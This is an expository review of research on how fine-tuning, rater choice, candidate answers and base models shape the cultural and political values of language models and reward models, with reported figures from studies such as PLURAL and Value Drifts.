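Early projects imitated what a group wrote or how it answered surveys. CommunityLM (2022) fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, left the language model unchanged and trained a small additional network to predict a group's survey answers from a few examples. Their method beat the best alternative they tried by 7.1 per cent on average across 22 American demographic groups, and by 8.4 per cent across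 14 countries. But predicting a group's survey answers doesn't make a model give advice as that group would. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their PLURAL dataset with two projects from 2024. CultureLLM used survey data summarised by country, which loses disagreement within each country, and Modular Pluralism had several language models collaborate.

### Two hundred economics answers

Political fine-tuning gives the clearest evidence that a model's values can change. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced sets of answers to 200 economics questions, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to imitate one set at a time. The answers were dry, academic and defensible, and they kept to economics.

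The model trained on right-leaning answers moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and the one trained on left-leaning answers moved to the left, although none of these topics appeared in the training data. Neither changed much on neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The same pattern appeared in a multiple-choice version without an LLM judge and in Google's open Gemma-3. Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt shifted its answers in the same direction, but less. GPT-4.1 therefore already associated these economic views with other political views, and fine-tuning strengthened the association.

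So if a rater swap leaves a tilt unchanged, the reason is probably not that fine-tuning cannot move such a model. But Graham and colleagues found that the balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right. A team that had trained only on one group's answers could easily have mistaken such a shift for the group's influence. The effect also weakened when they rewrote the same answers in a chatbot's usual tone. Raters mostly choose between answers in that tone, so even a pool with strong views might move a model less than these short essays did.

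Some of the change was a general increase in extreme content. On prompts designed to draw out hard-left views, the right-trained model's score for extreme content rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the left-trained model's 0.37.

*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), which trained identical models towards American conservative and liberal views, puts the data needed for a political shift even lower, at two to three dozen examples. Real communities are seldom at either extreme. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) provides training data for five positions, from progressive left to conservative right, which would make a more moderate control. All of these datasets are political, and the question about grief would need a religious one.

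### Turning survey answers into advice

PLURAL applies the idea to whole countries. Agarwal and colleagues began with the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept 41 of its 59 groups of questions, those about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They dropped questions about personal practices and beliefs about the world, giving religious attendance and belief in God as examples. The dataset may therefore contain less about religion than the survey.

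They next selected 100 people from each of 20 countries, matched to the national mix of sex, age and education. For each person and each group of questions, a language model received the person's demographic details and survey answers and wrote five triplets, each containing a request for advice, a reply that fits the person's answers and a reply that goes against them. In one, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises staying out of the strike and reporting the danger through official channels. The language model then expanded each reply to read like a chatbot's. Models from three companies were used, and all the text was in English. Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 triplets in total, although 2,000 people, 41 groups of questions and five triplets for each would make 410,000.

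Most of the differences between countries remained after this conversion. A simple classifier identified which of five countries respondents came from 89 per cent of the time using their survey answers and 78 per cent of the time using their triplets, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. National stereotypes added by the language models could have helped the classifier, but Agarwal and colleagues also read 50 triplets and judged that 49 reflected the survey answers faithfully. They also found a few errors, including a cannabis shop in Japan, where marijuana is illegal.

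A harder problem is that a person's survey answers may not determine what advice they would want. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore a values questionnaire, and also asked them to rank the values that mattered in particular situations. The questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values a person would rank higher only about 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the study used a language model to match the two sets of values. Even so, a language model that writes advice from survey answers probably has to supply much of the content itself.

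### Five country models

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, with roughly 18,000 triplets per country. They tested these models on the same 900 dilemmas as the models trained on Community Alignment. They compared the results with managers' scores from GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. GLOBE had different respondents and a different theoretical basis from the training survey, the Integrated Values Survey, so a model could not do well just by memorising its training data.

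Compared with the original Llama, the average error fell by 15.7 per cent (Japan) to 27.7 per cent (India). The Indian model's error went from 1.30 to 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the error by at most 6.3 per cent, and giving it the country's GLOBE scores did not reliably help. The gains depend on the starting model. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the Brazilian training on two Qwen models without adjusting the settings, the error fell by only 6 to 7 per cent.

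Real survey answers seem to have mattered. For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues used the same procedure to generate triplets from invented Indian personas instead of Indian survey respondents. Fine-tuning on about 5,000 triplets from each source reduced the error by 7.0 per cent with the personas and 18.1 per cent with the survey answers. Language models' existing associations with India therefore account for only part of the gain.

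Ratings from Community Alignment helped moderately for India and not at all for Brazil. Agarwal and colleagues had ample data, with about 54,000 Indian pairs and 33,000 Brazilian ones, all from conversations that raters had started themselves. But the ratings may have contained few judgments about values. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons PRISM's participants gave for their choices in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4 per cent of the comments mentioned agreement with an answer's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness. Even among the pairs of answers that differed most in values, only 10.4 per cent of the comments mentioned such agreement. People may act on values without mentioning them, so values could have influenced a larger share of the choices.

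Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 people to compare the models' replies without knowing which model had written them. In India, Brazil and Japan, 104 evaluators compared the PLURAL models with the original Llama. Another 72, in India and Brazil, compared the PLURAL models with the models trained on Community Alignment. Each evaluator saw ten dilemmas and, for each one, picked the reply they considered "more typical of values commonly held" in their country.

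| PLURAL model compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 72% | 58% (not significant) | 71% | 66% |
| Community Alignment model | 62% | 52% (not significant) | Not tested | 57% (not significant) |

The percentages are the estimated chance that an evaluator would choose the PLURAL model's reply. They probably exaggerate the difference an ordinary user would notice, because the dilemmas came from a set of 36 chosen for having the largest gaps in automated scores. The Indian and Brazilian evaluators were also mostly men and mostly under 30. The question was about what is typical of a country, which may favour a model that reproduces the country's public image. Yao and colleagues found that language models playing members of a culture usually matched what people thought their community valued more closely than what those people valued themselves.

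### The values that did not move

The table shows how the models' errors changed on each of GLOBE's nine dimensions, averaged over the five countries.

| Dimension | What it measures | Error after training on PLURAL |
|---|---|---|
| Performance orientation | Rewarding achievement | Fell |
| Power distance | Accepting hierarchy | Fell |
| Assertiveness | Being competitive and confrontational | Fell |
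| In-group collectivism | Loyalty to family and close groups | Fell |
| Future orientation | Planning ahead | Fell |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Relying on rules and order | Fell |
| Institutional collectivism | Favouring collective action and sharing | Fell modestly, less consistently |
| Gender egalitarianism | Treating men and women equally | Hardly changed |
| Humane orientation | Encouraging kindness and generosity | Rose |

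Agarwal and colleagues suggest that gender egalitarianism hardly changed because changing it conflicts with safety norms already present in language models. To match some countries more closely, a model might have to argue that men have a greater right to jobs than women. The starting model had been through training that can introduce such norms. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares chatbots from three model families with their pretrained versions and attributes their partisan lean mainly to the later training. But norms acquired this way do not necessarily resist further training. GPT-4.1 lost some of its restraint after training on 200 economics answers. When Graham and colleagues asked the right-trained model open questions about its views of various groups of people, 28 per cent of its answers contained extreme views, compared with none before training.

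There are more mundane explanations. An average over five countries can hide changes in opposite directions. The original Llama may also have been close to some countries' scores already, leaving little error to correct. Or the models that wrote the triplets, which have had safety training themselves, may have softened the replies that favoured men. Agarwal and colleagues maintain that the triplets contain faithful arguments for whatever respondents believed, including unequal rights to work, but few of the 50 they checked can have been about gender.

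Safety norms also probably don't explain the larger error on humane orientation. The language models had instructions to take sides and avoid sounding neutral, and the trained models may have learned a firmness that the judge scored as less kind. Researchers could test the safety explanation by repeating the training on a version of Llama modified to refuse less, like the ones Ali and colleagues used. If gender egalitarianism then moved as much as the other dimensions, the original model's norms had probably limited its movement.

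### Five models that resemble each other

The five models ended up much more alike than the five countries are. Agarwal and colleagues found that pairs of countries differed by an average of 0.494 points across the nine dimensions, while pairs of models differed by 0.089, so the models retained about 18 per cent of the variation between countries.

Most of the movement in the models' scores was probably common to all five. The Indian model's error fell by 0.36 points, so its scores must have moved by at least that much on average, but the five models differ from one another by only a quarter of that. A model trained on another country and 0.089 points away from the Indian model would have an error of at most 1.032 points (0.943 + 0.089) when scored against India. That would still be 21 per cent lower than the original Llama's error, compared with 28 per cent for the Indian model. Agarwal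 and colleagues did not report how well each model fits the other countries, but on these figures a typical one would have achieved at least three-quarters of the Indian model's gain without any Indian data.

The shared movement may have come from the triplets' style, from the habit of taking sides, or from values that are stronger in all five countries than in Llama. In the last case, the change in values would be real, but it would not show that the model had learned to distinguish India from Japan.

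Agarwal and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, to see whether DPO caused the loss of variation. In this method the model imitates the preferred replies and never sees the rejected ones. It retained 23 per cent of the variation after one pass through the data and 30 per cent after two. The DPO models retained 18 per cent, but they had made only one pass, so the fair comparison is with 23 per cent. The second pass accounts for more than half of the gap between 18 and 30 per cent.

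In theory, DPO should do worse than supervised fine-tuning, because at the β of 0.1 that Agarwal and colleagues used, ideal DPO hides the size of a majority, whereas ideal supervised fine-tuning would reproduce it. If 60 per cent of Indians and 80 per cent of Malaysians preferred the advice to obey one's parents, that advice would appear in the same shares of the two countries' examples. But supervised fine-tuning also lost at least 70 per cent of the variation, so DPO's objective cannot be the main cause. The models may have needed more training. Agarwal and colleagues report no DPO run with a second pass or a different β, so we don't know how far the 18 per cent depends on the settings.

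The models may also have learned more than the test detected. Of the 50 sampled triplets, 78 per cent mentioned the person's demographic details. In one, for example, a mother of two in a Zimbabwean village asks about going to war. The GLOBE dilemmas include no such details, so they would not detect values that a model expresses only to people who sound Zimbabwean.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The countries' scores come from managers' answers to a questionnaire and the models' scores from an LLM judge, so a point on one scale may not equal a point on the other. This could explain why the Indian model is still 0.943 points from India when the average distance between two of the five countries is only 0.494 points. The models retained more than 18 per cent if the judge compressed real differences, and less if some of the 0.089 points was same-pool variation, which Agarwal and colleagues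 did not measure. Neither problem much affects the comparison between DPO and supervised fine-tuning, since the same judge scored both.

### Smaller communities

A national average can improve while results get worse for some of the people it covers. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age and education. They then fine-tuned the models, with fewer than 1,200 training pairs, on the five groups whose answers each had matched worst. The error of Bielik, a Polish model, fell by 16.8 per cent, and its answers improved for all five groups. But the five groups it matched worst, which had been American before fine-tuning, were now all older Chinese people. Correcting the model for some groups had evidently changed how it answered for others,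 and a team that tested only the groups it trained on would have missed this.

Online communities are more sharply defined than countries, and their members vote on one another's comments. For *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities and tested whether models could recognise which comments a community valued. The best prompted language model reached 0.62, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Small language models fine-tuned on the comments reached between 0.64 and 0.71, and models built for classification reached 0.74. *CommunityBench* (2026), which covers 6,919 communities, similarly reports that 17 language models had limited ability to model what particular communities prefer.

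Fine-tuning thus picks up some local preferences that prompting misses. But recognising a popular comment is easier than writing one, and a comment may be popular on Reddit just because it is funny or well informed. These scores therefore do not show that a model fine-tuned on a religious forum would give religious advice.

### Local languages and American opinions

Several companies and research groups have built regional models by training existing models further on a local language, and they often promote them as culturally aware. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested six models built for Indian languages and six global models, and found little sign that training on a language gives a model the values of its speakers.

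They placed each model on the Inglehart–Welzel map using ten questions from the World Values Survey. With ordinary prompts, the United States was closer to India on the map than any of the six Indian models were. They then asked the models 94 opinion-poll questions on which Indians and Americans disagree. Three of the Indian models leaned significantly towards American opinion, and the other three were roughly neutral. Asking the questions in Hindi or telling the model to answer as an average Indian made little difference to these results.

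Part of the lean toward American answers may come from overconfidence. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 63 per cent of Americans and 17 per cent of Indians answered "very bad". Sarvam-M, one of the Indian models, gave that answer a probability of 98 per cent. This was closer to the American figure, but it did not represent Americans well either. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will tend to be closer to whichever public is more united on a question, even if its answers don't otherwise lean toward that public's values.

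Comparisons with the models' starting points are more informative, because they show what the regional training changed. Sarvam-M was closer to India on the map than the other Indian models, but Mistral 3.1, the French model it was based on, was closer still. Sarvam-M also leaned further towards American opinion than Mistral 3.1 did. It answered 35 per cent of questions about Indian etiquette correctly, compared with 61 per cent for Mistral 3.1. These questions test knowledge more than values, but the drop suggests that training in Indian languages can make a model lose some of what it knew about India.

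The same pattern appeared when 115 Indians wrote short essays, most of them with suggestions from either Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. Sarvam-M's first suggestions for a favourite food or public figure were non-Indian 92 per cent of the time, and included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. When a participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, the model suggested a barbecue. When told that the user was Indian, it suggested Indian foods and festivals every time, but its descriptions remained generic. Essays written with Sarvam-M's help were only slightly closer to unaided Indian writing than essays written with GPT-4o's help.

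These results do not prove that fine-tuning cannot teach a model Indian values, because the developers had hardly tried to. For at least three of the six models, they had machine-translated English training examples into Indian languages. A Hindi translation of an American reply about grief still recommends therapy. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suspect that the models lack text that Indians wrote for themselves, especially in pretraining, but they did not compare a model trained on translated Hindi with one trained on original Hindi. Krutrim-2, which an Indian company seems to have pretrained from scratch, also leaned strongly towards American opinion, so a developer's nationality evidently does not guarantee where the training text came from.

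## Changing the candidate answers or the base model instead of the raters

Models trained for different groups often end up more alike than the groups are, perhaps because the training runs had something in common. Most experiments that vary the candidate answers, the base model or the training method use an existing dataset or a language model as the rater instead of recruiting new people, so they are cheap to repeat with several models.

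### What people choose and what models write

Zhang and colleagues first compared the answers people prefer with the answers models give. The polling company YouGov surveyed 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matched to the national population. Each person read 20 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four short answers for each. On requests involving secular versus traditional values, one answer was secular, one was traditional, one was balanced, and the fourth was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's default answer. On other requests, the answers contrasted survival and self-expression values in the same way.

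The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests in their own words, and a GPT-4o judge compared each answer with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular and self-expression side. People's scores centred on the balanced answer and spread in every direction. To measure the overlap, Zhang and colleagues took the models' lowest score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. Only 41 per cent did, including some who were more secular than any of the models.

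The exact figure warrants some caution. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned the two dimensions, and the main analysis excludes the cases where someone chose Llama's default answer. Americans chose the default 61 per cent of the time, so an average American's score is based on five or six choices, or about three per dimension. With three choices, someone who picked at random could easily look strongly traditional. The models' scores vary less because they average over all the requests.

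Dropping the default answers may also hide a difference between countries. The default usually leaned towards secular or self-expression values, so people who chose it may have shared those values, or may simply have liked how it was written. Indians chose it only 35 per cent of the time, far less often than Americans. When Zhang and colleagues put these choices back, people's scores shifted towards self-expression but stayed balanced between secular and traditional. A large share of people therefore still preferred answers that the models seldom gave. (The models include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and are all more than a year old, so newer ones may behave differently.)

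### Candidates that differ on purpose

Developers usually sample each candidate answer independently, so the candidates will probably repeat any strong tendency the model has. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four answers began with "Of course!" and included a question about what was on the user's mind.

On average across the models, a set of four answers included at least one traditional answer for 15 per cent of the requests and at least one survival answer for 30 per cent. If traditional answers were equally likely for every request, each answer would have about a 4 per cent chance of being traditional, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is roughly 0.15. At that rate, a rater would have to read about 23 answers to have a 60 per cent chance of seeing a traditional one. Sampling answers with more randomness did not reliably help, because it varies the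 wording more than the values.

Negatively correlated sampling makes an answer less likely to appear if the set already contains a similar one. Zhang and colleagues did this with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four in a single output, so each answer depends on the ones before it. GPT-4o's replies to the procrastinator now ranged from advice to spend five minutes on the task to a reminder that life isn't all about productivity. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and coverage of survival values from 30 to 53 per cent, although the instruction mentioned neither. The models could already write such answers before they were given the instruction. For the user who is struggling with a loss, a set written this way is more likely to include a reply that draws on faith alongside the secular ones.

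### A rater who always wants the same thing

To test whether the candidate answers limit what a model can learn, Zhang and colleagues replaced the human raters with a GPT-4o judge that always chose the answer closest to one pole of a value dimension. No real pool of raters favors one pole so consistently, so the experiment serves as a positive control.

They used about 5,500 opening prompts from PRISM for training and 600 others for testing. The candidates were ordinary answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, or varied answers from Llama. Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, were trained first to imitate the judge's chosen answers and then with DPO. The table shows how often the judge rated the trained model's answer as closer to the desired value than the original model's. Fifty per cent means no change, and the smaller model comes first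 in each cell.

| Value the judge preferred | Ordinary answers from Llama | Ordinary answers from 21 models | Varied answers from Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 53%, 51% | 53%, 52% | 70%, 64% |
| Traditional | 49%, 50% | 56%, 53% | 81%, 82% |
| Self-expression | 68%, 59% | 63%, 62% | 96%, 87% |
| Survival | 51%, 58% | 62%, 60% | 81%, 85% |

When the candidates were ordinary answers from Llama, a judge that always picked the most traditional one did not make the models more traditional. Using 21 models to write the candidates helped only a little. Varied answers from a single model worked far better, even for secular and self-expression values, which ordinary answers already express. If all four candidates are equally secular, a model can't learn to be more secular from the choice among them.

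Zhang and colleagues also tested imitation alone and imitation followed by GRPO. Across all the fine-tuning methods, win rates were 43 to 68 per cent with ordinary candidates and 55 to 96 per cent with varied ones. Zhang and colleagues summarise the second range as around 70 to 90 per cent, which roughly fits three of the values, but win rates for secular values were only 55 to 70 per cent. The original models were already secular, which left less room for change. The judge could also declare a tie when the dimension was irrelevant to a question, and frequent ties would keep a win rate close to 50 per cent.

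The GRPO runs differed in β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Most runs with ordinary candidates used 0.4, since with weaker penalties some models collapsed into refusals or answered "no" to almost everything. Many runs with varied candidates used 0.1 or less. By the odds formula, a stronger penalty would by itself keep a model closer to its starting point. But for traditional values, Llama's runs with ordinary and varied candidates used the same β, and the varied ones still did better, at 83 per cent against 51 for the smaller model and 79 against 62 for the larger.

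The same judge, GPT-4o, chose the preferred answers and scored the trained models. Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their main point, which is whether a model can learn the judge's preferences, right or wrong. This is a good defence of the negative result, because a model that cannot learn GPT-4o's idea of traditional advice from ordinary candidates is unlikely to learn a devout rater's. The positive result is weaker, because some of the improvement may reflect the judge's mistakes. On 120 hand-labelled pairs, the judge was 86 per cent accurate on the secular–traditional dimension and 78 per cent accurate on the other. A win also shows only that the new answer was more traditional than the old one, and both could still be fairly secular.

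Raters cannot choose an answer they are never shown. If every candidate condolence message is secular, swapping the raters might change the tone of the model's condolences but would probably not change their secular tilt.

Showing raters varied answers doesn't ensure that they will choose according to their values. The GPT-4o judge considered only values, whereas people also care about qualities such as directness and layout. Most of the answers in Community Alignment came from negatively correlated sampling. Yet when Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues trained a model on its Brazilian ratings, the model came no closer to Brazilian values.

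### Reward models that start with a leaning

The reverse of a rater swap is to change the base model and keep the feedback the same. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this with reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They first examined ten public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma.

They had each reward model score possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the scores of two groups of words from a dictionary that psychologists compiled. "Agency" words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, and "communion" words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. The contrast resembles the choice between a job in a distant city and the family shop, though it is not the same as either Inglehart–Welzel dimension.

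Across 27 versions of the question, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed across 27 versions about the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect values. Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, but the gap was larger for the Gemma models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, compared with about four and two for the Llama models.

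Christian and colleagues also tested words for five moral concerns. For positive questions, Llama models ranked authority and fairness relatively high, while Gemma models did so for care, loyalty and sanctity. But the differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse when the models were asked about the worst thing. A model that valued authority more should have ranked it lower on that question, so these results may reflect how familiar the words are more than they reflect values. This matters for the secular–traditional dimension, which is closely related to authority and sanctity.

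The ten models had various developers and training data, but the base models seem to be the source of the agency–communion difference. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to the words before they become reward models, both in their instruction-tuned versions and in the purely pretrained ones. Christian and colleagues also turned the odds formula around, so that one can take any two models and calculate the reward that would turn one into the other. Up to a constant, it is

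reward for a word = β × log(second model's probability / first model's probability)

Rare words can get extreme values on this measure even if neither model would use them, so the researchers weighted each difference by the word's average probability in the two models. Turning the smallest Gemma model into a small Llama model would require the highest reward for "Freedom" and almost the lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

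### How much feedback it takes to remove the leaning

Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models, one from Llama 3.2 3B and one from Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings within each pair. One pair learned from Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons. Other pairs learned from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons in another dataset, Unified Feedback.

With Skywork, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Llama model raised its scores for words like "families" and the Gemma model raised its scores for words like "choice". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained. Christian and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Murthy and colleagues, which also found that differences between base models shrank during RLHF but did not disappear.

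More data narrowed the gap between the models, and the choice of dataset made little difference to its size. Overcoming the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Few of the groups in the retraining studies supplied that many. Even the Indian ratings in Community Alignment came to only about 54,000 pairs in Agarwal's experiment. A third model, based on Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion even more than Gemma did. Its gap from the other two remained after 106,000 comparisons, and with Skywork it seemed to widen slightly during training.

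Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. But the team used a technique meant to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings. This result is therefore less informative about ordinary training than the results from fewer comparisons.

These experiments tested small models, mainly with a single one-word question. Christian and colleagues used fixed random seeds, so we don't know how much the gap would vary between runs. They measured the reward models' scores but did not train chatbots with them. Still, the Llama and Gemma models learned from identical choices, so a difference in raters cannot explain the gap.

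If a chatbot's reward model inherits a leaning from the base model, the base model affects the result twice, first as the chatbot's starting point and again through the rewards. In the earlier example, Pool B preferred the traditional condolence by 60 to 40, so an accurate reward model would score it about 0.41 points above the secular one. If the reward model had inherited a secular leaning of 0.41 points, the two would cancel out. The chatbot would then stay 95 per cent secular, like its base model, whatever the value of β, so loosening the penalty would not help. DPO avoids the second effect because it has no separate reward model.

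### Whose opinions reward models score highly

Reward models from different developers may also share leanings. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven of them score the possible answers to opinion-poll questions, converted the scores into probabilities, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. In a second test, with PRISM's participants, the match with the participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The match depended much more on the reward model than on the group of people.

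The ranking of American groups by how well they matched was fairly similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Southerners with less formal education matched best. This seems at odds with the secular, self-expressive tilt in the 21 chatbots, but the measure may partly explain the difference. As with the country models tested on opinion polls, a reward model that spreads its probability evenly will resemble whichever groups are most divided. If less-educated Southerners gave more varied answers than other groups, they would match such a model well without favoring the same answers. Elle could check this by including an artificial model that gives every answer equal probability.

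Consistency also varied by type of group. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizenship. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group had very little effect. The models date from 2024 or earlier. They differed in both training data and base model, so these results can suggest a common leaning but cannot identify its cause.

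### Values set before the raters arrive

Instruction tuning may set many of a model's values before any rater compares two answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through instruction tuning and then preference training. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. They used GPT-4o to estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and two of the researchers agreed with its labels on 92 per cent of a sample of 100.

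The models changed quickly during instruction tuning, in ways that depended on the examples. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, the same model's probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, but its probability of a supportive one rose by 0.15. Of the relevant examples, 72 per cent were neutral in WildChat and 67 per cent were supportive in Alpaca. Developers usually choose such datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, and may not realise that the choice also affects its stance on immigration.

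Preference training with two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which understates some of their results. With UltraFeedback, support on climate change rose by as much as 0.27. Neutrality fell by 0.05 to 0.24 in all the results they report for three topics and three training methods, so the models became somewhat more willing to take sides. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's preferences, so that part of the experiment had no human raters to swap.

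The changes were probably modest because the preferred and rejected answers in both datasets usually took the same position and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had a language model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained one set of models with the supportive answer always preferred and another with the opposing answer always preferred. This amounts to an extreme rater swap, in which the new rater sees the same answers as the old one and always makes the opposite choice.

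The result depended on the training method. DPO raised a small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 when the rater always preferred supportive answers. When the rater preferred opposing answers, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, since the model had rarely opposed immigration beforehand. SimPO, a variant that doesn't compare the model with its starting point, raised support by only 0.15. It stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin, which may explain the smaller change.

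The third method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a separate reward model. With PPO, the model's support for immigration changed by 0.00 under the supportive rater and by −0.02 under the opposing one. The choice of rater therefore made almost no difference to the model's stance, even though the raters had disagreed about every pair. A team that used only PPO could have concluded that the choice of rater doesn't matter.

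Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and weakening that penalty did allow larger changes. For DPO, however, they report that a larger β, which should strengthen the penalty, allowed larger changes. This conflicts with the odds formula and suggests that real training can be far from the ideal result.

Reinforcement learning may also have had too few opposing answers to work with. PPO learns from answers that the model writes during training, so if the model almost never opposes immigration, there are few opposing answers to reward. GRPO also learns from the model's own answers, yet it moved the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Those models had first learned to imitate the judge's chosen answers, which by itself had raised the win rate for traditional values to about 70 per cent, so they were already writing the kind of answer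 GRPO was meant to reinforce.

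## Whether shared guidelines make different raters agree

Suppose a developer tells raters in both Ohio and Uttar Pradesh that a good condolence should not assume the user is religious. Devout raters in either place who follow this rule will pick the secular reply. The models trained on the two groups' ratings will then match because of the rule, whatever the raters believe. Swapping raters under the same guidelines therefore partly tests the guidelines. Their effect depends on how many choices they settle and how closely raters follow them.

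### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting judgments. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one belief that the dataset's creators have written down, even if they disagree with it. A social media company needs this kind of data because its moderation software has to enforce company policy. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. Many creators never choose between the two, and their data neither record a range of opinions nor reflect one consistently.

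Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question and guidelines | Agreement between two raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition only) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

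Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. The raters agreed 74 per cent of the time, but they would have agreed about 67 per cent of the time if they had assigned the same mix of labels at random.

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, but a short definition removed none of it. Raters who had only the definition also tended to disagree about the same posts as raters who gave their personal opinion, so they probably fell back on their own views. This makes it less likely that the short shared definitions Ali and colleagues gave their participants made the groups' models similar.

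The experiment shows that guidelines can make individuals agree, but all 60 people came from one pool. Two pools with opposed convictions might still interpret the same guidelines differently. Röttger and colleagues point out that no guidelines cover every case, and they cite earlier research in which targeted instructions reduced but did not eliminate racial bias in hate-speech labels.

### Testing a reward model on new raters

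OpenAI's work on InstructGPT included an early test of whether a reward model depends on particular raters. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6 per cent of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4 per cent for the labelers they were trained on. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so their advantage over guessing was about an eighth smaller for the new group.

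The groups were small parts of one team, so the result is limited evidence that raters are nearly interchangeable. Each group had around eight of the roughly 40 labelers, and Ouyang and colleagues do not report dividing them by nationality or values. If the Filipino and American labelers had opposite tastes, most training sets would have contained both. The test is therefore closer to a measure of variation within one pool of raters than to a rater swap.

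The labelers had also worked from the same instructions and passed the same screening, in which OpenAI looked for at least 75 per cent agreement with its researchers on flagging sensitive text and comparing answers. The loss of accuracy may have been small because of the screening, the instructions, common human tastes, or the way a reward model averages its raters' choices, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

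In a second test, OpenAI hired more labelers from the same vendors without screening them, and used none of their choices for training. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. They also agreed with one another 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for the screened labelers, although the two groups may not have judged the same comparisons. Screening is therefore unlikely to explain all the agreement. But choosing between InstructGPT and GPT-3 is fairly easy, because GPT-3 often failed to do what the user had asked, and people with different beliefs, such as a believer and an atheist, can both prefer the answer that does the task.

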